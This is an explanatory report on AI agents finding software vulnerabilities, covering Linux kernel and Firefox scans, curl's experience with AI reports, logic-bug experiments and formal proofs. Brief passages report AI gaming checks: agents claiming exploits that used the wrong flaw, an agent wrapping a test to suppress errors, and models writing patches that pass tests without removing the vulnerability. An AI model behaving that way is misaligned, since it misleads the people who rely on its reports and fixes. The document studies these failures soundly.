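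Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The team extrapolated from these to the thousands of reports that no contractor had checked. The contractors' agreement is good evidence about the reports they read, but extrapolating from it is risky because the team sent the most severe findings for human review first, so the 198 were probably not typical.

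#### Firefox

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, did much of the work of confirming the flaws that AI found in the browser. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Carlini and colleagues count 112 bugs reported to Firefox, all of them confirmed. If both figures describe the same work, as seems likely, about four in five of the confirmed bugs were not vulnerabilities.

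Later totals also need careful reading. The often-quoted 271 Firefox flaws found with Mythos Preview will not match a count of CVE numbers, because Mozilla's advisories often group many memory errors under one number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Mozilla has patched, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

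#### The Linux kernel

OpenAI's scan of October 2026 is the largest of these searches for which the results of each stage are public. ITPro identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber. The agents were looking for ways in which someone with an ordinary account could gain root access, which means complete control of the machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the figures:

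| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the agents reported | 2,308 |
| Flaws that agents reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that gave root access | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Root-access flaws patched in the main kernel by the end of the scan | 61 |

The scan cost $1.2 million in computing, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. Other agents could not reproduce a quarter of the findings. Punto Informatico calls these false positives, but TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* attributes only 3% of them to mistaken analysis by the model. If that is right, most of them are undecided rather than false, and the first agents' accuracy was above 75%, the share of findings that other agents could reproduce.

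Even a working exploit needed checking, because it could reach root without using the flaw it was meant to confirm. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different, unknown flaw. OpenAI tightened the rules and added an independent check that each exploit used the right flaw.

OpenAI's security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers, so most of the confirmation came from OpenAI itself. When the scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, 61 of the flaws had been patched in the main kernel, 43 more had patches waiting, and another 299 were under public discussion. TechRadar takes these figures as a sign that not all the flaws were new. Others may have found some of them first, since many people were using AI to search the kernel. Linux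 Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that the number of vulnerabilities per kernel release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 between versions 6.9 and 7.2.

### From "experts missed it" to "better than experts"

The OpenBSD flaw existed for 27 years, but nobody knows how many hours people spent reading that part of the code, or whether anyone was looking for an acknowledgement with an impossible starting point. Some code gets hardly any attention. TechSpot notes that most of the kernel's recorded vulnerabilities are low priority or affect obsolete drivers and abandoned features, where a flaw might survive because few experts had a reason to look.

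Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, by contrast, had a budget of $20,000, which would buy 250 hours of an expert's time at the $80 an hour used in the earlier example. An expert who spent that time looking for ways to crash OpenBSD might have found this flaw, different ones, or nothing. None of the published scans included a comparison with an expert given the same budget.

The flaws that AI itself misses are harder to see, but successive scans give some idea of them. Root.cz's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* reports that the October scan of Linux found about five times as many root-access flaws as a July scan with another OpenAI model, even though maintainers had been patching the kernel in between. The July scan found roughly 190 flaws. Unless many of the others entered the kernel after July, it missed at least four-fifths of the flaws the two scans found between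 them. The October scan may have missed flaws too, but nobody knows how many.

Different models searching the same code also find mostly different flaws. Zou reports that in a test on 14 projects, the most productive model found 235 confirmed vulnerabilities, and no other model found 185 (79%) of them. The least productive model found 139, including 93 that no other model found. With so little overlap, many flaws probably remain that none of the models has found.

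Experts also took part in most of these searches. They chose the targets, built the test machines and caught errors such as the 20 misattributed exploits. *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026), about the software company Okta's scan of its own code, reports that results were best when experts and agents worked together and taught each other. The search itself may need less expertise. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious type of vulnerability overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

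The case for superhuman performance is strongest when measured by the number of serious flaws found in a given time. Google's kernelCTF programme pays researchers who break into a hardened version of the Linux kernel. Help Net Security reports that the programme had accepted 26 root-access exploits based on previously unknown flaws in 2026. OpenAI's agents produced 21 such exploits against an adapted version of the same target in 112 hours, for about $33,000. The comparison is imperfect because Google had not judged OpenAI's exploits, the researchers' hours are unknown, and some researchers may have used AI too. But specialists had a financial reason to find these flaws, and the agents came close to their total for the year in less than five days. Given this result and the 948 flaws from the main scan, it is hard to believe that any human team could match the agents' pace on this particular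 check.

Some reported totals can't be used for comparison because outsiders have no way to check them. Zou claims that NOVA found 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. NOVA confirmed these itself, by building a demonstration of each flaw and replaying it in a clean environment. Unit 42 compared the findings with public records and found only 85 matches. It takes this as evidence that the rest are new, but false findings would also have no match.

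Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* notes that Unit 42 has not named any affected project, published a CVE number or said when it reported any of the flaws to maintainers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether maintainers would accept 90% of NOVA's findings or 30%. The findings may well be real, and keeping unpatched flaws secret is normal and responsible.

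The number of separate flaws in the total is also unclear. Over half of the findings came from 82 projects, and 17 PHP projects alone produced 2,740. NOVA recorded 4,141 cases in which an application could reach a flaw in another package it uses. If the total of 14,090 includes those cases, the number of separate flaws is closer to 10,000.

Only 8% of NOVA's findings were memory errors, crashes, or other flaws that fuzzers are good at finding. Many of the others were permission flaws, where a program lets users do something they shouldn't be able to do. A demonstration can show that the program let an ordinary user open a certain record, but whether that is a defect depends on who the developers meant to have access, which they may never have written down.

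## Checking against a stated standard and against an unstated one

For many problems, machines should make good checkers because checking is easier than making, as people often argue. This argument assumes that somebody has already supplied the test, and perhaps nobody has done so for the permission flaws in Unit 42's scan.

### Why checking can be easier than making

Suppose the parcel company has 50 parcels to load into four vans, and some pairs must not travel together because their contents would react. There are 4^50 ways to load the vans, or about 10^30. Clever methods skip most of them, but nobody knows a method that stays fast on every problem of this kind as the number of parcels grows. Checking a finished plan is easy, because 50 parcels form only 1,225 pairs and the clerk only has to confirm that no forbidden pair shares a van.

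Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. It contains yes-or-no questions, such as "is there a safe way to load these parcels?", for which a short piece of evidence can quickly confirm any "yes". More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a test *V* such that

the answer for *x* is yes exactly when some *w* makes *V*(*x*, *w*) accept,

where the length of *w* and the running time of *V* both stay below a fixed power of the length of *x*. In the example, *x* is the list of parcels and forbidden pairs, *w* is a loading plan, and *V* is the clerk's check. Nobody has proved that any problem in NP lacks a fast method of solution, though most computer scientists believe that many do.

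A claimed defect has the same form, with the program as *x* and a reproducer as *w*. An agent may need days to find the reproducer, but confirming it takes one run.

### Showing that no defect remains

The definition of NP covers only "yes" answers. If no safe loading plan exists, nobody knows a kind of evidence for this that would always be short and quick to check. Claims about code have the same imbalance:

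- A defect exists if the program breaks the standard on at least one input.
- No defect exists if the program meets the standard on every input.

A single note that overruns the buffer is enough to prove that the label program has a defect. Suppose the programmer then lowers the limit to 63 characters and wants to show that no note can overrun the buffer. If customers can type 95 different characters, there are about 4 × 10^124 notes of the maximum length alone, too many to test one by one. Approving a change means claiming, at least implicitly, that every case is acceptable, so approval can be hard even when confirming a defect is easy.

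Reasoning can replace the search. Only a note's length affects whether it fits, so 64 cases (lengths 0 to 63) cover every possible note. A formal proof applies the same kind of reasoning to much more complicated code, though by Rice's theorem no automatic method can succeed on every program.

Without a proof, people can at least estimate how many defects remain. Category Labs, a company that develops the Monad blockchain, describes a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of frogs in a pond. If one search finds *n*₁ defects, a second finds *n*₂, and *m* defects turn up in both, then

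estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

If two searches find 30 and 40 defects, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 30 × 40 / 12 = 100. Together the searches found 58, which leaves an estimated 42 still to be found. The formula assumes that the searches are independent. If both checkers favour easy defects, their findings will overlap more than chance would predict, and the estimate will be too low.

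### When nobody has stated the standard

The loading problem includes a rule about forbidden pairs. Memory errors are similar because writing outside a buffer is wrong in any program, so developers can use one sanitizer to check thousands of otherwise unrelated programs.

Logic bugs have no such universal test. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as behaviour that conflicts with a program's invariants, the implicit rules about how it should work. Suppose the label program prints the previous customer's delivery note when a customer leaves the note blank. The program doesn't crash, and every byte stays inside the buffer. The behaviour is wrong only because a label should carry its own customer's note, which nobody wrote down because it was so obvious. Other rules are less obvious, and a checker can know them only from experience with the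 project.

Sometimes the documentation leaves the intended behaviour open. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic searched 25 open-source projects and found 162 combinations of settings that the software accepted although the documentation did not explain what they should do. In one case, the first setting made clients prove their identity with certificates, and the second, which should only have delayed that check, switched it off. The conflict went unnoticed for more than two decades. The purpose of each setting was clear in that case. When it is unclear, a checker can report the combination, but only the developers can decide whether it is a defect.

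### Anthropic's logic-bug experiment

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes an Anthropic test of how much it helps a model to know which invariant, or rule, a program has broken. The test set contained 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database program SQLite, eight from the PNG image library image-png, three from the compression library zstd and one from Brotli, also a compression library. In the blind trials, Claude Mythos 5 received only the source code from before the repair. In the informed trials, it also received the invariant that the bug violated.

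The researchers compared four methods. In agentic code review, an agent reads the code and investigates anything suspicious, much as in the large security scans. In an informal correctness proof, the model writes an argument in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, which can reveal a step that does not hold. In the third method, the model assists a fuzzer. In the fourth, it directs symbolic execution, in which an engine runs the program on symbols, such as "a note of length *n*", and calculates which actual values would make the program take a given path.

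Each method had three runs at each bug, and the researchers counted the bug as found if any run succeeded. In each run the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs, which the researchers scored only after the run ended. An input succeeded if the repaired and unrepaired versions of the program responded to it differently. The repaired version was the standard, so this scoring works only for bugs that somebody has already fixed.

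| Method | Bugs found from source code alone | Bugs found when told the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| LLM-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| LLM-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

In the informed symbolic-execution trials, the model identified 13 bugs by reading the source code, but the engine confirmed only two of them. The elaborate tools therefore added little to the model's own reading. The researchers assumed that a successful input meant the model had understood the broken rule. With 1,000 inputs per run, a few successes could have been luck, but the poor results for fuzzing suggest that lucky inputs were rare.

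When Mythos 5 knew the invariant, its recall rose from 52% to 95% in code review and from 38% to 100% in informal proofs. It could nearly always build an input that broke a rule it knew. Its main difficulty was thinking of the rule, and the researchers say that forming a hypothesis from source code alone remains a challenge. Without the invariant, code review found 11 of the 21 bugs and informal proofs found 8, a difference too small to show that code review is the better method.

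The informed trials gave the model more help than a specification would. The researchers told it which rule the program had broken. A full specification would list all of the many rules SQLite has to obey, and the model would still have to decide which ones to suspect. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much recall would improve with better documentation.

Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* reports a similar gap from an informal test. Five models wrote code for ten situations that often cause failures in working systems, then reviewed it. Over 3,000 trials, the reviews caught the critical failure 13% of the time. When asked what could break in production, the models identified it every time. In one case, the code retried a failed request after one second, then two, then four, and the reviews called the logic sound. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used it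 at once, the models explained that the clients would retry at the same times and hit the server in waves, and they recommended adding random variation to the delays. The models could identify the problem, but a general request for a review rarely led them to it. The question about 1,000 clients, however, nearly gave them the answer.

#### Newer models and remembered bugs

Anthropic also ran blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Because the bugs were public, some of the improvement could have come from memory. To test this, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code.

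Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none of the bugs. Sonnet 5 appeared to recall three, but it claimed about as often to remember bugs that the researchers had made up. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024 and at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards. There were nine bugs that no model recalled, so results on those are less likely to depend on memory.

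| Model | Found among the 9 bugs no model recalled | Found among the other 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 5 | 10 |

Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs (56%) and ten of the other twelve (83%). Memory may explain part of the difference, but the twelve may also be easier, since Opus 4.5 did better on them too and recalled none of them. The rise from zero to five among the nine suggests that newer models are better at finding logic bugs, although a model may have learned something about a bug that it can't recall when asked.

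#### Findings outside the test set

The runs also produced 316 findings that were not among the 21 known bugs, all in old versions of the programs. The researchers had no repaired versions to check these against, so they used a language model as a judge to verify the findings and remove duplicates. Maintainers had already fixed or known about 189 of them, which gives the judge some independent support. Anthropic was reporting the other 127, and until maintainers respond, the evidence for those is mainly one model's assessment of another model's output.

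In a separate search of current software, agentic code review found a flaw in macOS that could give a local user root access. It also found one in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks firmware (the chip's built-in software) before running it. The Caliptra flaw could have let the chip run unverified firmware. Informal proofs found several dozen problems in the compiler for the programming language Rust, and more than 100 in the Linux component that checks whether small programs called eBPF programs are safe to run in the kernel. In one case, the Rust compiler accepted code that could read memory the program had already released, even though the code used only the part of the language meant to prevent this. The compiler and the kernel component have unusually clear standards, since both exist to reject unsafe programs, and that may have made it easier to form hypotheses.

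### How an agent infers a standard

If nobody supplies the rule, an agent has to work it out from the surrounding evidence. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent that turns the rules it infers into tests. An ordinary test checks one example, such as whether the note "Ring twice" appears correctly on the label, while a property-based test checks a general rule, such as "every note within the limit appears unchanged". The programmer states the rule and the kind of input it applies to, and a program generates inputs to try to find one that breaks the rule.

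The agent reads function names, type annotations, comments and documentation, and looks at how other code uses each function. It then proposes properties, writes tests for them using the Python tool Hypothesis, and runs them. A failed test may mean the agent has inferred the wrong rule, and a passed test may be trivial, so the agent reviews both before it reports anything. In one run, it found that it had wrapped a passing test in code that suppressed errors. Without the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug.

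Some of the agent's rules came from mathematics. The numerical library NumPy has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which yields only positive numbers. The agent tested for this and got some negative ones. Its proposed fix was wrong, and the researchers had to trace the fault to a numerically unstable calculation themselves, but NumPy's maintainers accepted a repair. Other rules came from a function's purpose. One function in an Amazon library cuts a table of data into slices, so joining the slices should restore the table. It did not, because the function kept returning the first slice.

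The agent produced 984 reports across more than 100 Python packages. The researchers checked 50 by hand and judged 56% valid, but only 32% both valid and worth reporting. They then had the model score all the reports against a rubric. Among the top-scoring reports, 86% were valid and 81% were both valid and worth reporting.

As a further test, the researchers sent five of the more interesting bugs to the maintainers of the packages. The maintainers of python-dateutil, a library for handling dates, rejected the one about their Easter function, which sometimes returns a date that is not a Sunday when the user asks for the Julian calendar. The agent's rule that Easter falls on a Sunday is correct, but the function returns a Julian date, and Python works out the day of the week as if the date were Gregorian. The maintainers said they intended this behaviour. Maaz and colleagues conclude that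 when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property to test.

An agent can also infer a rule that hides the defect. The label program's length test accepts 64 characters, so an agent that relied on this test would conclude that 64 is safe. To notice the mistake, it has to compare the test with the size of the buffer. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an article from Imperial College London, describes a method that forces the model to write down its assumptions and then fuzzes them. Developers can also read the written assumptions and correct a misunderstanding before the agent reports many findings based on it.

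Some tools ask the developer for the standard instead. According to iTnews' *AWS unveils new software bug finder*, users of Amazon's Project C2 supply a link to their code and a sentence or two about the kind of bugs they want to find. Amazon says the service, which uses mathematical logic to check code, has found about 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects.

### When the standard is written in prose

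A prose description may still be too imprecise for a reliable verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a Python function, and asked whether the function met the requirement. The models could not run any tests. Jin and Chen used more than 700 tasks from three public benchmarks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one, so that they could count both the correct functions a model rejected and the buggy ones it accepted.

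The models often rejected correct code. The simplest prompt asked only for a yes or a no, another also asked for a short explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation and a repair. The models wrongly rejected code more often when the prompt asked for more, although people commonly expect a model to judge more carefully if it has to explain itself. The wording may be partly responsible, because the fullest prompt required an explanation and a repair only if the model answered "no", which may have suggested that there was something to repair.

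The wording of the requirements may also have caused some of the errors. For example, "return the largest number in the list" does not specify what should happen if the list is empty, so a model that rejects a function for failing on an empty list has added its own rule. That could be a useful comment in a real project, but the rejection is wrong if the task is to check whether the function meets the requirement as written.

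The study can't separate the effect of loose requirements from the weakness of the models. Four of the five were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two fairly small open models. The fifth was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found just one of the 21 bugs in Anthropic's experiment. Stronger models may well reject correct code less often. Jin and Chen also propose a safeguard that doesn't depend on a better model. They run the original function and the model's suggested repair on the same tests, so that the results can expose a mistaken rejection.

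Tests are more precise than prose, but they cover only the cases that somebody chose. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models repair six serious vulnerabilities. The models often added fragile code that passed the tests without removing the cause of the vulnerability. A checker that used only those tests would have approved these repairs.

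### How a proof attempt exposes bugs

A formal specification is more precise than prose and covers cases that tests leave out. Category Labs used formal specification on Monad and found bugs that Claude missed in ordinary reviews before or afterward.

Monad gains speed by deciding on the order of transactions before it has executed the latest ones. When the network accepts a transaction, it relies on the sender's balance from three blocks (batches of transactions) earlier. The sender may have spent the money since then and be unable to pay the fee. To prevent this, Monad reserves 10 units of its currency in each account for fees. The designers wanted to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs, because the whole chain would halt if one could not.

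In the first draft of the design, the network checked after each transaction that the sender had not spent the reserve. But Bob's transaction can trigger a program attached to Alice's account, and that program can send all of Alice's money elsewhere. Alice then can't pay for a transaction that the network has already accepted from her. The team found this bug in July 2025, while trying to prove the property in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. The proof had to cover whoever sent the next transaction, and checking Bob's balance did not guarantee anything about Alice's. In June 2026, the team gave the same draft to Claude Opus 4.8 to review. It missed this bug, which the team considers simple in hindsight, but found another that may be subtler.

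A later bug was in the C++ code, which the first proof did not cover. Monad executes transactions in parallel using provisional balances. It records what each transaction assumed about those balances and reruns the transaction if an assumption was wrong. The code for the reserve check read a balance without recording the assumption it relied on. With unlucky timing, a transaction could go through based on an outdated balance, and this crashed one computer on Monad's test network.

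Claude Opus 4.8 failed to find this bug in repeated trials with the code and the design document. The team then gave it a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch. It produced a false one, but when they asked it in the same conversation to look for a counterexample, it found the bug.

The specification gave the model something exact to test, but the new instruction may also have helped, since it told the model to look for a failure. The team has noticed that agents can spend days trying to prove a false statement, then find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. Writing only the specification and asking for counterexamples is therefore much quicker than completing a proof, but it offers no guarantee if the search finds nothing.

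Newer models may have less need to attempt a proof in order to find bugs. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 missed a third bug in an ordinary review but found it while attempting a proof. By June, Opus 4.8 could find that bug in an ordinary review. Category Labs cautions that it ran too few trials for firm conclusions, and that the newer model may have seen the earlier proofs or discussions in its training data.

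### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Once a proof assistant has accepted a proof, people don't need to trust whoever wrote it, which matters when the writer is a language model. As with seL4, the guarantee covers only the statement proved and depends on the proof's assumptions. lean-zip shows how much that can leave out. Ten AI agents wrote this version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language. One of the main theorems is, in simpler notation:

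for all *data* smaller than 1 gigabyte and every compression *level*, decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*.

The theorem proves that every file in that range, however unusual, comes back undamaged. But two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, so the theorem alone does not show that the program makes files smaller. It also does not cover a file that an attacker built by hand, because the compressor did not produce that file. lean-zip has other theorems about parts of the compression process, but none about the code that unpacks ZIP archives.

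*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early, then told the agent to attack it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. After nearly 106 million runs, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but had found two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

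One bug was in the unverified archive code. When that code opens a ZIP file, it reads the expected data size from the header and requests that much memory. A 156-byte file whose header lists a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashes the program. Extending the specification and proof to the archive code could have prevented this.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved a block of 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into a 23-byte block. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this bug. A proof about lean-zip could not reveal it, because such proofs assume the runtime works.

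Proving properties of the compiled machine code removes one such assumption, that the compiler translated the source code correctly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports such a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions, according to РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*. One bug it found, in an image decoder, appears only with nearly 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so a fuzzer that favours small inputs would be unlikely to trigger it.

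These proofs largely answer the objection about showing that no defect remains, because each covers every input that its specification allows. They apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor and in a simulated version of Linux. They run to about 180 million lines, too many for a person to read, so Rocq checks them. Rocq doesn't check whether the specification describes what the developers wanted. A specification that ruled out only crashes would still allow the label program to print the previous customer's note.

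## False alarms and the judgment of which flaws matter

A proof or a reproducer can show that a program behaves in a certain way, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it. Whoever triages a finding has three questions to answer:

- Is the description true?
- Is the behaviour a defect?
- Is the defect serious?

Suppose a checker reports that a 30-character note overruns the buffer in the label program. Running the program once shows that the report is false. If the checker reports that the program refuses a 70-character note, the report is true, but the programmer intended the refusal, so it is not a defect. The overrun at the 65th byte is a real defect, but if the company's order form cuts every note to 50 characters, no customer can trigger it and the repair can wait.

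A checker can use the code to tell whether a description of a program's behaviour is true, often by running it once. Whether that behaviour is a flaw, and how much it matters, often depends on what the developers intended and how people use the program. A checker that sees only the code can therefore describe the behaviour accurately and still misjudge how much it matters.

### False and useful reports at curl

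curl is an open-source program and library for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about the project's experience with AI in a series of posts, including *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). They make it possible to follow one set of maintainers as the reports they received changed.

In 2025, people sent curl 185 security reports, and fewer than 5% described real security problems, according to KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*. Reports had doubled since 2024, yet the team found and fixed fewer vulnerabilities. False reports became so frequent that Stenberg stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities. He was convinced that AI had produced them, partly because they took 400 lines to explain what a person would explain in 50. The senders were mostly anonymous and didn't discuss how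 they had written the reports, so nobody knows exactly what share came from AI.

Other people were already using AI on curl with much better results. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) credits AI tools, mainly those from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026. Their findings probably included a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Part of the difference may be due to who reviewed the findings before they reached curl. AISLE's search eventually led to 35 published vulnerabilities, and Stenberg notes that a skilled team was behind its tools.

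Reports from outsiders also improved. In April 2026, Stenberg estimated that about one report in ten described a vulnerability and that most of the others described real bugs. By the autumn, invented reports had practically disappeared, although every recent report involved AI to some extent. The maintainers now had many mostly accurate reports to assess.

### The Mythos scan of May 2026

On 6 May 2026, Stenberg received the results of a Mythos scan that someone with access to the model had run for him. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code. The model reread the source behind each suspected flaw before recording it, and it listed five as "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

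curl's security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one, at low severity. It considered another an ordinary bug. The remaining three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, so the team called them false positives. The model may well have described the behaviour correctly in all three cases. Rereading the source code could not reveal the mistake, because the developers had recorded in the documentation that they knew about the behaviour.

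The scan also produced about twenty findings that the model classed as ordinary bugs, and hardly any were false alarms. The model was noticeably more accurate on these than on the five vulnerabilities it claimed, though five is too few for a reliable estimate of precision.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, since he saw no sign that it found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to more fixes than Mythos did, but he acknowledges that they went first and so had more and easier bugs to find. He still considers AI tools much better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers.

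### OSS-Scanner's 45 claims

OSS-Scanner is an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. curl's maintainers signed up for it, and on 5 November 2026 they received an email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one of them as medium severity and the other 44 as low. The findings came with reproducers, and many had suggested patches. The maintainers reached these initial verdicts:

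| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Wrong way round | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 identified a defect in curl, a precision of 91%. Five identified a vulnerability, a precision of 11%. Anthropic had presented all 45 as vulnerabilities, so by that standard 40 were false alarms. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks bugs were labeled vulnerabilities far too readily.

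The backwards finding reported curl's correct behaviour as the flaw. Its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described, so a maintainer who applied the patch without checking it would have made curl less safe.

In Anthropic's earlier test, security contractors agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity ratings on 89% of the reports they reviewed. curl's maintainers kept the scanner's rating for only four of the 45 findings, or 9%. They lowered the one medium rating to low and decided that the other 40 findings were not vulnerabilities. The two groups of reports differ, since the contractors saw the most severe findings first, and low-severity findings are closer to the line between a vulnerability and an ordinary bug. Even so, a model's agreement with hired reviewers may not predict its agreement with the people who maintain the software.

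OSS-Scanner can also find serious flaws. In September, an Anthropic researcher used it to find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. While curl uploads data, a malicious server can interrupt the transfer in a way that leaves curl with a pointer to memory it has already released. curl may then download data from the server into that memory and treat part of that data as the address of code to run. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened its release cycle by two weeks to get the fix out sooner.

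An attack would need an upload of about 135 kilobytes and a particular sequence of memory allocations, which varies between systems. The team thought an attempt would most likely just crash curl, so it rated the flaw high instead of critical.

### Why maintainers' verdicts are also judgments

An application can combine curl's many options in an almost unlimited number of ways. Stenberg says that AI models now construct strange combinations that make curl do something unexpected, although no real application is likely to use them. In other cases the problem would occur every time, so a developer would notice it before releasing the application. In both cases the report is accurate and the behaviour may be a defect, but fixing it would protect nobody. To recognise this, a checker has to know how people use curl.

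Stenberg says that AI is still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity, but that human reporters are too. curl's experience therefore shows that models are now much better at finding bugs than at judging which ones matter, but not that they are worse than the people who used to send reports.

The maintainers had also decided to treat more unlikely or far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, including some they would once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl had turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of OSS-Scanner's. Some of that gap comes from the stricter standard and some from the scanner, but nobody has reassessed the 45 findings under the old standard to find out how much each contributed.

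Maintainers have practical reasons to be strict about what they accept as a vulnerability. Each accepted vulnerability needs a CVE number and an advisory, and everyone who distributes curl may have to respond to it. Stenberg describes the main maintainers as overloaded and says he aims to reject more reports of flaws that would not harm any users. That may be a sensible use of their time, but it means their verdicts partly reflect how much work they can take on.

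Other people can challenge the curl maintainers' verdicts. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can object to a rating and the maintainers will reconsider it if the argument is convincing. The CVE system also has an appeals process, through which somebody else can assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability that curl has refused. The 11% is therefore the scanner's precision as judged by one team, under rules it had recently tightened.

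The 36 ordinary bugs also took work. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a maintainer had to read through an overly long report and write the fix. When Stenberg described the results, 11 of the bugs were still open. He thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the scanner kept sending such trivial findings.

### A strict playbook and a sweeping one

A scanner can spare maintainers some of this work by reporting only its best-supported findings, but it may then leave out real vulnerabilities. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) give an example of this trade-off between recall and precision in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*. Their system, EVOHUNT, develops a playbook of written instructions for an agent that looks for vulnerabilities. The playbook covers where to search, when to stop and how much evidence a finding needs.

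The playbook starts empty. One agent searches old versions of programs whose vulnerabilities are now public, and a second compares its findings with the known vulnerability. A third edits the playbook to address the failures. EVOHUNT then runs the old and new playbooks on the same programs and keeps whichever scores higher, without changing the model.

Wang and colleagues did this once with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and once with GLM-5.1, an open model, using 813 vulnerabilities published from 2023 to 2025. The playbook from GPT-5.4 became strict, limiting the search to three to six parts of a program at a time and favouring findings backed by a working exploit. The playbook from GLM-5.1 became sweeping. It repeats, more than thirty times, instructions to list everything and continue searching, and it accepts weaker evidence.

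The researchers then tested the playbooks on 371 vulnerabilities published in the first four months of 2026. The agents looked for the known vulnerability in each case and could also report anything else they found. An AI judge picked out the findings it considered high or critical in severity. Human reviewers checked a sample of those that did not match the known vulnerability.

| | GPT-5.4 with strict playbook | GLM-5.1 with sweeping playbook |
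|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities found, out of 371 | 23 (6.2%) | 42 (11.3%) |
| Findings judged high or critical | 120 | 412 |
| False findings in the human-checked sample | 0 of 25 | 13 of 29 |

If the samples are typical, all 120 findings on the strict list are true, and the sweeping list contains about 246 true findings and 166 false ones, a precision of about 60%. The sweeping list has roughly twice as many true findings, but somebody has to separate them from the false ones. These estimates are rough because the samples are small. Even if 11% of the strict playbook's unmatched findings were false, a sample of 25 would contain no false ones about one time in twenty.

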